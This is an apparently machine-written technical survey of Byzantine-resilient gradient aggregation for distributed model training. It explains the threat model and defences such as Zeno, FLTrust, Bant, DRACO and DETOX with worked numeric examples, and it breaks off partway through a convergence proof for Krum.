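# Byzantine-resilient gradient aggregation: statistically robust rules and the variance-to-norm ratio condition

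## Distributed training when some workers send false gradients

Byzantine-resilient gradient aggregation is a set of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. A large model takes too long to train on one machine, so engineers split the work. Each machine computes a proposed correction to the model from its share of the data, and a central machine combines the proposals, usually by averaging them. Every machine affects the average, including one with a defective chip or a hostile owner. These methods replace the average with functions whose output a minority of bad inputs cannot change arbitrarily.

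The term "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine generals problem of Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which commanders must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, rather than only crash. The problem is more pressing at large scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when it trained large models on 16,000 graphics processors. Most of those failures stop the job, so they are easy to notice. Machines that keep running and send bad numbers are harder to detect.

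### One round of training

A model's d parameters form a vector w, and a loss function Q(w) measures how badly the model performs on average over the data. The gradient of Q at the current parameters, called the *true gradient*, is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Calculating the true gradient over all the data takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples.

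In the parameter-server architecture, n *workers* compute these estimates and a *server* holds the parameters. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, set out round t of the protocol as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters wₜ to all n workers.
2. Each worker i draws a batch of b examples x₁, …, x_b at random and averages the gradients on them: gᵢ = (1/b) Σⱼ ∇Q(wₜ, xⱼ).
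3. Each worker sends gᵢ to the server, which counts a missing gradient as the zero vector and applies an *aggregation rule* F to turn the n vectors into one.
4. The server updates the model, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γₜ F(g₁, …, gₙ), where the learning rate γₜ sets the length of the step. The next round begins from wₜ₊₁.

In ordinary training, the aggregation rule F is the mean. *Garfield* (2020) also describes a decentralised variant without a server, in which every machine sends its gradient to the others and aggregates the gradients it receives. Most of the theory, however, assumes a server.

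An honest worker's gradient is random because its batch is random. The gradient is *unbiased* if its expected value equals the true gradient, which holds when workers sample their examples uniformly and independently. The *variance* of a gradient is its expected squared distance from its mean, which is E‖gᵢ − ∇Q(wₜ)‖² for an honest worker. This is one number for the whole vector, the sum of the variances of its d coordinates. The gradient of a batch of b independent examples has 1/b of the variance of a single example's gradient, and the mean of n honest gradients has 1/n of the variance of one. The second reduction is much of the reason for using many workers, and a rule that discards gradients loses part of it.

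### The threat model

Most later work takes its assumptions from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), whose conference version is titled *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). Up to f of the n workers are *Byzantine* and may send any vector. The server is given f but not the identities of the Byzantine workers. The remaining workers, at least n − f, are *honest*, meaning that they follow the protocol and send unbiased gradients. The Byzantine workers can collude, and whoever controls them knows the aggregation rule and sees the honest gradients before choosing what to send.

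*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), a framework that adds robust aggregation to TensorFlow, assumes a still stronger attacker, with unlimited computing power and access to the full training set. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), the attacker even knows the random bits that the server generates, so the server gains nothing by randomising its rule. Few real attackers could have all this. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic because a guarantee against the worst possible vector also covers every milder fault, without anyone having to model the faults one by one. However, such a guarantee can require much stronger conditions on the honest gradients than protection against an ordinary hardware fault would.

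Some assumptions favour the defender. The server is assumed to be trustworthy, though Blanchard and colleagues note that engineers could replicate it to avoid a single point of failure. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) drops this assumption and requires the total number of servers to be at least three times the number of Byzantine servers plus one, so tolerating one Byzantine server takes at least four servers. Workers must also have verifiable identities. Otherwise, a single attacker could register as hundreds of workers (a Sybil attack) and exceed the bound f on the number of Byzantine workers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, suggest that the organisers register participants in advance. They also assume that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training, which matters when a server tracks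 workers from round to round.

Robust aggregation rules depend most on the assumption that all honest workers draw their data independently from the same distribution. Honest gradients then scatter around the true gradient, so a gradient's distance from the others is evidence of a fault. This evidence is weaker in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model on data that never leaves them, because honest participants' gradients also differ when their data come from different distributions.

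### The faults behind the model

Guerraoui and colleagues divide Byzantine gradients into erroneous and malicious ones. Erroneous gradients come from software bugs, loss of numerical precision, mislabelled examples in a worker's local data, and network delays, for example, when a slow machine returns a gradient for parameters the server has already replaced. Malicious gradients come from participants who want to spoil the model.

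Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without signaling an error, is one source of false gradients. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report that Meta traced six unplanned interruptions to it in 54 days of training, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. They ran each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests beside a healthy machine on the same training job. After every step they copied the healthy machine's parameters onto the faulty one so that errors could not build up. The largest gradient error, across all machines and steps, was 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient. Most of these faults were therefore small in any single step, but some of the machines caused sudden jumps in the loss when the team fine-tuned models on them.

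Much larger errors are possible. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the matrix multiplications of small language models. The gradient's length normally stayed near 2, but some flips in the backward pass, which computes gradients, pushed it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and a few made it infinite. These were stress tests on one processor, with more frequent faults than operators report from large systems, so they show how large an error can be but not how likely it is. Wan and colleagues explain that in a cluster, the averaging step carries one corrupted gradient into every worker's update, and engineers then struggle to tell which machine sent it. Over three months they counted about 55,000 training incidents, of which 148 showed up as NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for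 an undefined result. A single NaN among the inputs turns the whole average into NaN.

Deliberate attacks were a minor concern when one company owned all the machines used to train a large language model, but they are more of a concern when anyone can take part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet and let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for doing the same with individually owned consumer devices. In the Covenant system, a validator tested how sampled submissions affected the loss and chose which participants to include. The system then rescaled each contribution relative to the median length so that no single one could dominate the average.

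### Why no weighted average is safe

Averaging is one member of a larger class, the linear rules, which multiply each submitted vector by a fixed weight and add the results:

F(g₁, …, gₙ) = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ, with every λᵢ non-zero.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker defeats every rule in this class. Suppose worker n is Byzantine and the attacker wants the output to be some vector U. Worker n sends

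gₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁).

When the server multiplies this vector by λₙ, the factor 1/λₙ cancels, the remaining terms subtract exactly what the honest workers contributed, and only U is left. The attacker can repeat this in every round and so determine the model's whole trajectory. Adding honest workers does not help, because the Byzantine vector cancels their sum however many terms it has. Changing the weights does not help either, unless the server gives the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, which requires identifying that worker.

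Exact cancellation requires knowing the other gradients, but an attacker who doesn't know them can still send a vector so long that it outweighs them.

A small example makes the damage concrete, and the same numbers will serve to compare other rules. Let n = 7 and f = 2, and let the model have a single parameter, so that each gradient is one number:

| Workers | Gradients sent | Mean |
|---|---|---|
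| Five honest | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Two Byzantine | −10, −10 | −10 |
| All seven | | about −2.16 |

The honest gradients are all positive, which means the loss rises as the parameter grows, so the server should lower the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, their mean would lower it by 0.098. But the mean of all seven gradients is (4.9 − 20)/7, about −2.16, so the server raises the parameter by 0.216, which is more than twice the correct distance and in the wrong direction.

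Anyone who looked at the list would spot the value −10, but the attacker can instead choose values that produce a specific mean. The mean is −1 if both Byzantine workers send −5.95, and zero if both send −2.45. With a zero mean, the model stops learning, and the update contains no large number to alert an engineer.

### Why the classical cure costs too much

Distributed systems have long used state machine replication to tolerate Byzantine faults. Several machines perform the same operations on the same inputs and agree on a result, so a faulty minority is outvoted. Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways to apply this to gradients and reject both.

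In the first approach, the workers all process the same batch. A trusted server needs 2f + 1 copies of each computation to outvote f false answers. With f = 2, that means five machines per batch, so the seven machines of the example could complete only one batch per round, as much as a single worker would without replication. The system must also send the same data to every machine in the group. A simple vote works only if honest machines return identical numbers, but parallel hardware often adds the same figures in a different order and rounds them differently. Ma and colleagues needed a compiler that fixes the order of instructions to make their healthy machines agree exactly.

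In the second approach, each worker uses its own batch and the group agrees on one of the proposed gradients. Nobody can then confirm that the chosen gradient came from real data without repeating the computation. Damaskinos and colleagues add that the system performs n computations and exchanges the messages needed to reach agreement, but keeps only one result. They consider replication feasible for the server, whose task is deterministic, but not for the workers, which exist to share the heavy computation.

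Redundancy-based schemes repeat some gradient computations across workers, and suspicion-based rules score the submitted gradients using data that the server holds. Statistically robust rules only compare the submitted gradients with each other.

### Why honest workers must be in the majority

A server that can only compare the workers' gradients cannot guarantee an accurate answer when half the workers may be Byzantine. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) contains a short proof, adapted here to gradients. Suppose three of six workers send −1 and the other three send +1. The correct answer is −1 if the first three are honest and +1 if the last three are. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases and has no other information. If a method guaranteed an answer within 1/2 of the correct one with up to three Byzantine workers, its output would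 have to be within 1/2 of both −1 and +1, which is impossible because they are 2 apart. Randomising the method does not help. If each guarantee may fail with probability at most 1/3, both must hold together with probability at least 1/3, which is also impossible.

Hence f must be smaller than n/2. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports a simulation on handwritten digit recognition in which two robust rules worked well with up to 40% malicious participants, but one of them broke down at 50%.

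When each worker sends a single number, an honest majority is also enough to keep the median within the range of the honest values. Blanchard and colleagues point out that when n is greater than 2f, at least one honest value is at or below the median and at least one is at or above it, whatever the Byzantine workers send. But a gradient is a vector of d numbers, where d can be in the billions, and vectors have no natural order that would define a median.

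## Three families of defence and what each assumes

A server needs an honest majority if the submitted gradients are all it has to go on. If it also holds some data, or decides which data each worker processes, it can check gradients by other means. Guerraoui and colleagues divide aggregation rules into three families according to the information they use:

- *Statistically robust* rules use only the gradients that workers submit now or submitted in earlier rounds.
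- *Suspicion-based* rules also use a training set that the server holds, sampled from the same distribution as the workers' data.
- *Redundancy-based* rules require honest workers to share the same training data, so that the server can detect false gradients by comparing answers that ought to agree.

### Suspicion-based rules: testing gradients on the server's data

The most direct test of a gradient is to take the step it implies and measure whether the loss falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, built an aggregation rule on this test. Each round has four steps:

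1. The server broadcasts the parameters w and waits until all n gradients have arrived.
2. It draws a small random sample from its own data. Let Q̂(w) be the average loss on this sample.
3. It gives each gradient a score: Score(gᵢ) = Q̂(w) − Q̂(w − γgᵢ) − ρ‖gᵢ‖².
4. It discards the c gradients with the lowest scores and averages the other n − c. The number c must be at least f and less than n.

The first two terms of the score estimate how far the loss would fall if the server updated the model using gᵢ alone. The last term, in which ρ is a small positive constant, penalises long gradients, because a short faulty gradient does less harm and the honest ones cancel it more easily. The server draws its sample only after the gradients arrive. Otherwise, attackers who learned the sample could send gradients that lower the loss only on those few examples.

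This example uses the seven workers from the earlier one, with loss Q(w) = w²/2 and current parameter w = 1, so the true gradient is 1. We set γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005. The table gives the scores for two possible server samples. The representative sample has the same loss as the full data, w²/2. The unrepresentative sample has loss (w − 2)²/2, which is minimised at w = 2, whereas the full-data loss is minimised at w = 0.

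| Gradient | Score, representative sample | Score, unrepresentative sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.121 | −0.139 |
| 1.1 | 0.103 | −0.117 |
| 1.0 | 0.095 | −0.106 |
| 0.9 | 0.086 | −0.094 |
| 0.6 | 0.058 | −0.062 |
| −10 (two Byzantine workers) | −1.55 | 0.45 |

With the representative sample and c = 2, the server discards both Byzantine gradients and outputs 0.98, the mean of the honest ones. With the unrepresentative sample, the Byzantine gradients score highest because they would move the parameter from 1 to 2, where the sample's loss is lowest. The server then discards the honest gradients 1.3 and 1.1 and outputs −3.5, the mean of the remaining five. In this case the defence does worse than plain averaging, which gave −2.16.

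Zeno can work with a Byzantine majority because a gradient's score depends on the loss, not on how many other workers sent something similar. If five of the seven workers sent −10 and the two honest ones sent 1.1 and 0.9, a server with the representative sample and c = 5 would still output 1.0. In general, if all the submitted gradients are ranked by score and the honest ones are ranked separately, the i-th best submitted gradient must score at least as high as the i-th best honest one. Otherwise, i honest gradients would rank above it and it could not be in i-th place. The server keeps at most n − f gradients, so each one it keeps, Byzantine or not, scores at least as high as an honest counterpart, even if only one worker is honest.

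From this, Xie and colleagues derive a bound on the expected change in loss in one round:

E[Q(w − γF)] − Q(w) ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇Q(w)‖² + γV(c − f + 1)(n − f)/(n − c)² + (L + β)γ²G/2

Here F is Zeno's output, V and G are upper bounds on the variance and mean squared length of an honest gradient, L measures how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and β = 2ρ/γ². The first term is the progress ordinary gradient descent would make, and the other two are noise. Choosing a larger, more cautious c increases the middle term. For n = 7 and f = 2, the factor multiplying γV is 1/5 at c = 2, which matches the variance of the mean of five honest gradients, but it rises to 5 at c = 5. Unlike the guarantees for most statistically robust rules, the bound does not require V to be small compared with the true gradient.

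However, *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the proof, which treats Q̂ at the new parameters as an unbiased estimate of Q. That is correct for parameters chosen independently of the sample, but Zeno uses the sample to decide which gradients to keep, so the new parameters depend on it. The flaw also undermines Xie and colleagues' practical claim that a sample of one example is enough, which they based on their bound not depending on the sample's size.

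In experiments separate from the proof, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 20 workers and a server sample of four examples. When 12 workers sent gradients with the sign reversed, Zeno was the only rule they tested that avoided divergence. The others were the mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum, which selects one gradient that lies close to its neighbours. Zeno's server evaluated the loss at 21 points on four examples, or 84 evaluations, whereas Krum needs 190 distances between pairs of gradients. On the rough assumption that each operation takes time proportional to d, Zeno needs less computation than Krum.

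### Trust scores: FLTrust and Bant

A server can also use its data to compute a gradient of its own and compare directions. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, designed such a rule for federated learning. The server collects a small clean *root dataset*, of about 100 examples, and computes its own vector g₀ on it in every round. Workers may take several local training steps and send the total change in their parameters, and the server does the same for g₀. Each worker then receives a trust score:

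TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

A vector that points the same way as g₀ scores 1, and one at a right angle or more scores 0. The server rescales every vector to the length of g₀, so that nobody can dominate by sending a long one, and takes the average weighted by trust:

F = (1/Σⱼ TSⱼ) Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ

The server does not need to know f. A Byzantine vector still enters the average if it makes an acute angle with g₀, so an attacker who knows the rule can shift the average somewhat. Cao and colleagues optimised an attack to do this and tested it on handwritten digits with 60% of the workers malicious. The test error was 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attack.

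FLTrust's final error is provably bounded for any number of malicious workers, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere) and root data from the same distribution as the workers' data. The bound also grows with √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, it multiplies the noise level of the gradients by about 190 before any other factors enter, so it is of little use for neural networks. The evidence for FLTrust on such models is experimental.

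The 2026 rule Bant combines trust scores with Zeno's test. Let Δᵢ = Q̂(w) − Q̂(w − γgᵢ) be the fall in the sample loss due to worker i's gradient. The worker's weight in round t is

ωᵢᵗ = (1 − β)ωᵢᵗ⁻¹ + β max(0, Δᵢ)/Σⱼ max(0, Δⱼ),

where β now sets how much the current round counts. The server skips any gradient that raises the sample loss in the current round. The memory of earlier rounds keeps an honest worker's weight from collapsing after one unlucky batch, and the server no longer has to choose a cutoff c. Bant needs one honest worker. Its error bound includes a term for the server's sample, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N for N examples, and a term for the differences between honest workers' data, which does not shrink. The proof assumes a convex sample loss, though a variant that chooses the weights by minimising that loss has a proof for non-convex losses.

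Molodtsov and colleagues tested these rules on heart recordings from five hospitals, with the server holding 100 examples from a public dataset. They scored detection of atrial fibrillation by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is perfect. Without an attack, all three rules scored above 0.92. When three hospitals sent random gradients, Bant scored 0.948, FLTrust 0.617 and Zeno 0.163. FLTrust and Zeno also fell below 0.02 when only two hospitals attacked, sending vectors within the normal spread of the honest ones. These comparisons come from Bant's own designers, who also found Zeno sensitive to its cutoff. Even so, they show that a proof or design that allows for a Byzantine majority does not ensure good results against a minority.

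The server's data also raise a privacy problem. Guerraoui and colleagues consider this whole family of defences not private, because the server must hold examples from the workers' distribution. Cao and colleagues argue that the examples need not come from the workers. Google, for instance, asked its employees to type on its phone keyboard to create such a dataset. But employees may not type like the public, and FLTrust works only if the root data do not differ too much from the workers' data. Molodtsov and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a sample that represents every participant, and say collecting one would defeat the privacy aims of federated learning.

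### Redundancy-based rules: exact recovery by voting

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, accept the extra computation that replication requires, which Blanchard and colleagues rejected. Replication lets the server recover exactly the average it would have computed without any Byzantine workers.

DRACO's simpler scheme, the repetition code, divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and assigns the same examples to everyone in a group. Each worker sends the sum of the gradients on its examples. The server takes the majority vector from each group and adds these vectors together. Since a group contains at most f Byzantine workers, at least f + 1 of its members send the same correct vector.

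Suppose six workers, one of them Byzantine, process a batch of six examples whose gradients are 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Here f = 1, so each group has three workers.

| Group | Gradients of its examples | Sums the workers send | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 3.6, 3.6, −10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4 |

The total is 6.0, and dividing by six gives 1.0, the exact mean of the batch. Sending a more plausible value such as 3.5 would not help the Byzantine worker, because the vote discards any answer that differs from the majority's.

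The method makes no assumption about the loss or the spread of the gradients. Training produces the same updates as it would without an attack, so any convergence proof for ordinary training still applies. Chen and colleagues also prove that recovering the exact sum requires at least 2f + 1 copies of each computation on average. With only 2f copies, f false answers could tie with f true ones. The number of copies cannot exceed the number of workers, so f must still be less than n/2, and near that limit every worker must process the entire batch.

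A second scheme, the cyclic code, arranges the examples in a circle and assigns each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. Each worker sends a weighted combination of its gradients, and the server uses these combinations to locate the Byzantine workers and then solve for the correct sum. This takes the same amount of repeated computation but does not require n to be a multiple of 2f + 1.

Chen and colleagues measured the cost on ResNet-152, a large image classifier, with 45 workers of which five were Byzantine. The times are in seconds per round, for an attack in which the Byzantine workers always sent the same constant vector:

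| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.64 | 27.99 | 0.09 | 29.72 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.81 | 39.36 | 7.98 | 68.15 |
| Geometric median | 1.72 | 39.74 | 212.31 | 253.77 |

With DRACO, workers spent nearly 13 times as long computing gradients as in ordinary training, but the total time only slightly more than doubled because communication took most of the time in ordinary training. On a system with faster communication, the repeated gradient computations would make up more of the total. DRACO was much faster than the geometric median, a statistically robust rule, because the implementation of the median used in the comparison took over three minutes per round.

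### Voting first, then a robust rule

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the repetition by accepting that some group votes may be wrong. The server randomly assigns workers to groups of r, where r is odd and can be much smaller than 2f + 1. All workers in a group process the same examples, and the server takes the group's majority answer, or the zero vector if there is no majority. It then divides these answers into larger groups, averages within each, and applies a statistically robust rule to the averages.

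Random grouping works because a Byzantine worker has no effect unless it shares its group with enough others to outvote the honest members. In the experiments there were 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, in 15 groups of three. The expected number of corrupted answers is

15 × (number of triples with two or three Byzantine workers)/(number of triples) = 15 × 410/14,190 ≈ 0.43.

The corrupted share thus falls from 11% of the workers to about 3% of the answers, and five Byzantine workers can never control more than two groups of three. DRACO would need 11 copies of each computation to guarantee exact recovery here, whereas DETOX uses three. DETOX's guarantee depends on chance, so it fails if an attacker can choose which workers to corrupt after the server has formed the groups.

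Rajput and colleagues prove that when the share of Byzantine workers is small, the expected number of corrupted answers falls exponentially as the group size r grows. Setting r to about 3 + 2 log₂ f keeps that number below one, but the proof requires f to be at most n/80. Their experiment used one Byzantine worker in nine, far above that limit.

In the "a little is enough" attack, colluding workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the gradients and shift their own vectors by a small multiple of the standard deviation. Against this attack on CIFAR-10, DETOX raised the test accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 43.7% to 86.2%, and that of Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several gradients, from 45.2% to 80.3%. Voting may not explain all of the improvement, because each group's answer came from 96 examples, compared with 32 for each worker in the ordinary version,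 so the robust rule also received gradients with a third of the variance.

DRACO and DETOX both require the server to control the data, because it must assign each example to several workers. Rajput and colleagues say that DETOX does not preserve privacy and cannot yet be used for federated learning. Like replication in general, both methods have trouble with rounding differences between honest machines.

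### Statistically robust rules: comparing what the workers send

Statistically robust rules need neither trusted data nor shared batches. Some, such as Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, use only the current round's gradients. Others also use gradients from past rounds. Either each worker sends a running sum of its gradients, or the server keeps a record of what each worker has sent. Past gradients help because a steady bias adds up over many rounds, while an honest worker's random errors tend to cancel.

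Statistically robust rules are the natural family for federated learning, because workers can keep their examples to themselves and none repeats another's computation. The privacy protection is limited, since gradients can reveal training examples to a curious server, and Guerraoui and colleagues cite an attack that extracts them. Still, these rules need only the gradients that workers already send in ordinary distributed training.

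The drawback is that the server has no outside standard for judging a gradient. Suppose the five honest workers send 4, 2, 1, −0.5 and −1.5. Their mean is 1.0, close to what it was before, but their standard deviation is now about twice the mean instead of a quarter of it. If two Byzantine workers each send −1.5, they match an honest worker exactly, and the server cannot identify them by comparing the seven values. The median of all seven is −0.5, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction even though most workers are honest. With the representative sample from the earlier example, Zeno would discard two of the three copies of −1.5 and return the correct mean of 1.0. DRACO would recover the batch average regardless of the spread.

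The classical guarantees for statistically robust rules require the standard deviation of an honest gradient to be at most a constant times the length of the true gradient. Xie and colleagues object that this requirement becomes harder to meet as the parameters approach an optimum, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise in the honest gradients need not.

The table compares the assumptions and costs, with DETOX in a row of its own because it combines voting with a statistically robust rule.

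| Approach | Main assumptions | Byzantine workers tolerated | Extra computation per round | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically robust | Honest workers sample the same distribution, and their gradients vary little relative to the true gradient | Fewer than n/2, and fewer still for some rules | On the server: proportional to nd for the coordinate-wise median, n²d for Krum | None beyond sending gradients |
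| Suspicion-based (Zeno, FLTrust, Bant) | The server holds clean data that represent the workers' data | Up to n − 1 in principle | On the server: n + 1 loss evaluations on the sample for Zeno, one extra model update for FLTrust | The server needs examples like the workers' own |
| Redundancy-based (DRACO) | The server assigns the data, and honest workers return identical answers | Fewer than n/2, with 2f + 1 copies of each computation | On the workers: 2f + 1 times the gradient computation | Several workers process each example |
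| Voting plus a robust rule (DETOX) | As for DRACO, plus random groups and independently sampled batches | At most n/80 in the proof, n/9 in the experiments | On the workers: r times the gradient computation, with r near 2 log₂ f in the proof | As for DRACO, and the server owns the data |

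## The resilience guarantee and the variance-to-norm ratio condition

The server has no outside standard for judging the output of a statistically robust rule, so Blanchard and colleagues defined a guarantee, called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, that holds on average over the honest workers' random batches, whatever the Byzantine workers send. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the most widely used definition of a robust aggregation rule.

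### Direction and moments

Let g be the true gradient at the current parameters, and let G be an honest worker's random gradient, whose expected value is g. At least n − f of the submitted vectors are independent copies of G, and the other f are Byzantine and may stand anywhere in the list. Let F be the rule's output and let α be an angle of at least 0° and less than 90°. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions:

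- *Direction:* ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0.
- *Moments:* for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of honest moments, such as E‖G‖² · E‖G‖² for r = 4, in which the exponents add up to r.

The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when that angle is acute. The direction condition requires the component of E[F] along g to be at least 1 − sin α times as long as g. With α = 30°, for example, a short step using F lowers the loss on average at least half as fast as one using the true gradient.

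García-Márquez and colleagues read α as the largest angle between E[F] and g. *Supplementary proofs*, the technical supplement to AGGREGATHOR, likewise describes a "correct cone" of angle α around the true gradient. The direction condition alone does not guarantee that the angle is at most α. For example, if g = (1, 0) and E[F] = (0.5, 10), the inner product is 0.5, which is enough for α = 30°, but the angle between the vectors is about 87°. The bound on the angle does hold for rules whose expected output is close enough to g, and proofs usually establish the direction condition by showing that it is.

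The moment condition limits how long the output can be. For r = 2 it has the form E‖F‖² ≤ c₁E‖G‖² + c₂(E‖G‖)². A rule satisfies it if its output is never longer than a fixed multiple of the honest gradients' total length. Plain averaging fails because a Byzantine worker can make the mean arbitrarily long. But the definition doesn't limit the coefficients c₁ and c₂, so the moments of the output can still be large.

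To see what the two conditions do in a proof, suppose that the loss is *L-smooth*, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. One update with learning rate γ then satisfies

E[Q(w − γF)] ≤ Q(w) − γ⟨g, E[F]⟩ + (Lγ²/2)E‖F‖².

The direction condition guarantees that the middle term lowers the loss by at least γ(1 − sin α)‖g‖². The moment condition keeps the last term below a fixed multiple of γ²E‖G‖². Halving the learning rate γ halves the guaranteed decrease but quarters the bound on the last term, so a small enough step lowers the loss on average.

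### From a distance to a ratio

The direction condition must hold for every vector that the Byzantine workers might send, so Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, consider it nearly impossible to verify directly. Proofs usually bound a distance instead.

Suppose that E[F] always lies within distance r of g. Then E[F] = g + e for some error vector e of length at most r, and

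⟨E[F], g⟩ = ‖g‖² + ⟨e, g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − r‖g‖ = (1 − r/‖g‖)‖g‖².

E[F] lies in a ball of radius r around g, and the worst error points directly against g. If r is less than ‖g‖, the direction condition holds with sin α = r/‖g‖. A line from the origin tangent to this ball makes the angle α with g, so here E[F] does lie in the cone of half-angle α around g.

If r is greater than ‖g‖, the ball contains the origin, so E[F] can stay inside the ball and still point the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack on Krum and the coordinate-wise median that exploits this gap. Against the median, the Byzantine workers send values opposite in sign to the true gradient, which can make the inner product negative.

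The radius r depends on how much the honest gradients vary, which their standard deviation s = √(E‖G − g‖²) measures. For each rule, someone has to prove a bound of the form r ≤ s/k, where k depends on n and f. Substituting this bound gives sin α = (s/‖g‖)/k, which is less than 1 exactly when

s/‖g‖ < k(n, f).

This is the variance-to-norm condition, or *VN condition*. The left side is the *VN ratio*, and the right side is the rule's *tolerance constant*, k. Sin α is the share of the tolerance that the honest workers' noise uses up. In their earlier paper, Guerraoui and colleagues allow the ratio to equal k, but α would then be 90°, which the definition excludes. The VN condition implies only the direction condition, so the moment condition needs a separate proof.

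A small case shows where k comes from. Three workers, one of them Byzantine, each send a single number, and the server takes the median. The median lies between the two honest values, so its error is at most the larger of their errors e₁ and e₂, and therefore at most √(e₁² + e₂²). The expected value of this square root is at most √(2s²), or about 1.41s, so r ≤ 1.41s and k = 1/1.41, about 0.71.

For a rule with k = 0.5, honest gradients with s = 1, and a true gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, the VN ratio is 0.2, so the condition holds. The expected output lies within 2 of the true gradient, which gives sin α = 0.4 and α ≈ 24°. The worst expected output the bound allows is (1.8, 2.4). Its inner product with the true gradient is 15, compared with 25 for the true gradient with itself. Under any attack, a short step using the rule's output therefore makes, on average, at least 60% of the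 progress that the same step using the true gradient would make.

Papers write the VN condition in different ways. The ratio above divides a standard deviation, rather than a variance, by a norm. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* squares both sides and requires κ²E‖G − g‖² < ‖g‖², where κ = 1/k, so a larger κ makes the condition stricter. Comparing the squared ratio with k instead of k² can give the wrong result. If the variance is 0.25 times the squared norm and k = 0.4, the condition fails because the VN ratio is √0.25 = 0.5, even though 0.25 is less than 0.4. Blanchard and colleagues write the variance as dσ², so their σ² is the average variance of one coordinate, and their condition is η(n, f)√d σ < ‖g‖ with η = 1/k. In a model with a million parameters and σ = 0.001, the standard deviation of the whole gradient is therefore 1.

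### The convergence theorem

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges under five assumptions, stated here for a general tolerance constant k:

1. *Loss.* Q is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
2. *Step sizes.* The learning rates γₜ add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
3. *Honest gradients.* They are unbiased, and for r = 2, 3 and 4 there are constants such that E‖G‖ʳ ≤ Aᵣ + Bᵣ‖w‖ʳ.
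4. *VN condition.* There is a single angle α < 90° such that the VN ratio is at most k sin α at every w.
5. *Behaviour far from the origin.* Once ‖w‖ exceeds some radius, the true gradient is longer than some positive constant and makes an angle of at most β with w, where α + β < 90°.

The true gradient ∇Q(wₜ) then converges to zero with probability 1.

The step sizes γₜ = 1/t satisfy the second assumption. Their sum is infinite, so the parameters can move as far as needed, and the sum of their squares is finite, which limits the accumulated noise. A constant learning rate violates the assumption, so the theorem does not cover many practical training runs, including the experiments of Guerraoui and colleagues, who used a rate of 0.5 throughout. The assumption about distant parameters means that the gradient at those parameters points roughly outwards, so a step against it moves them back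 inwards. Blanchard and colleagues describe such a loss as "convex enough" beyond a certain horizon.

The proof has three stages:

1. *The parameters stay in a bounded region.* Outside a radius √D, the proof tracks the penalty (‖w‖² − D)². Since E[F] makes an angle of at most α + β with w, each update pulls the parameters inwards by an amount proportional to γₜ, while the noise adds terms of order γₜ² or smaller. The penalty contains fourth powers of w, so its change involves fourth powers of ‖F‖, which is why the definition controls four moments.
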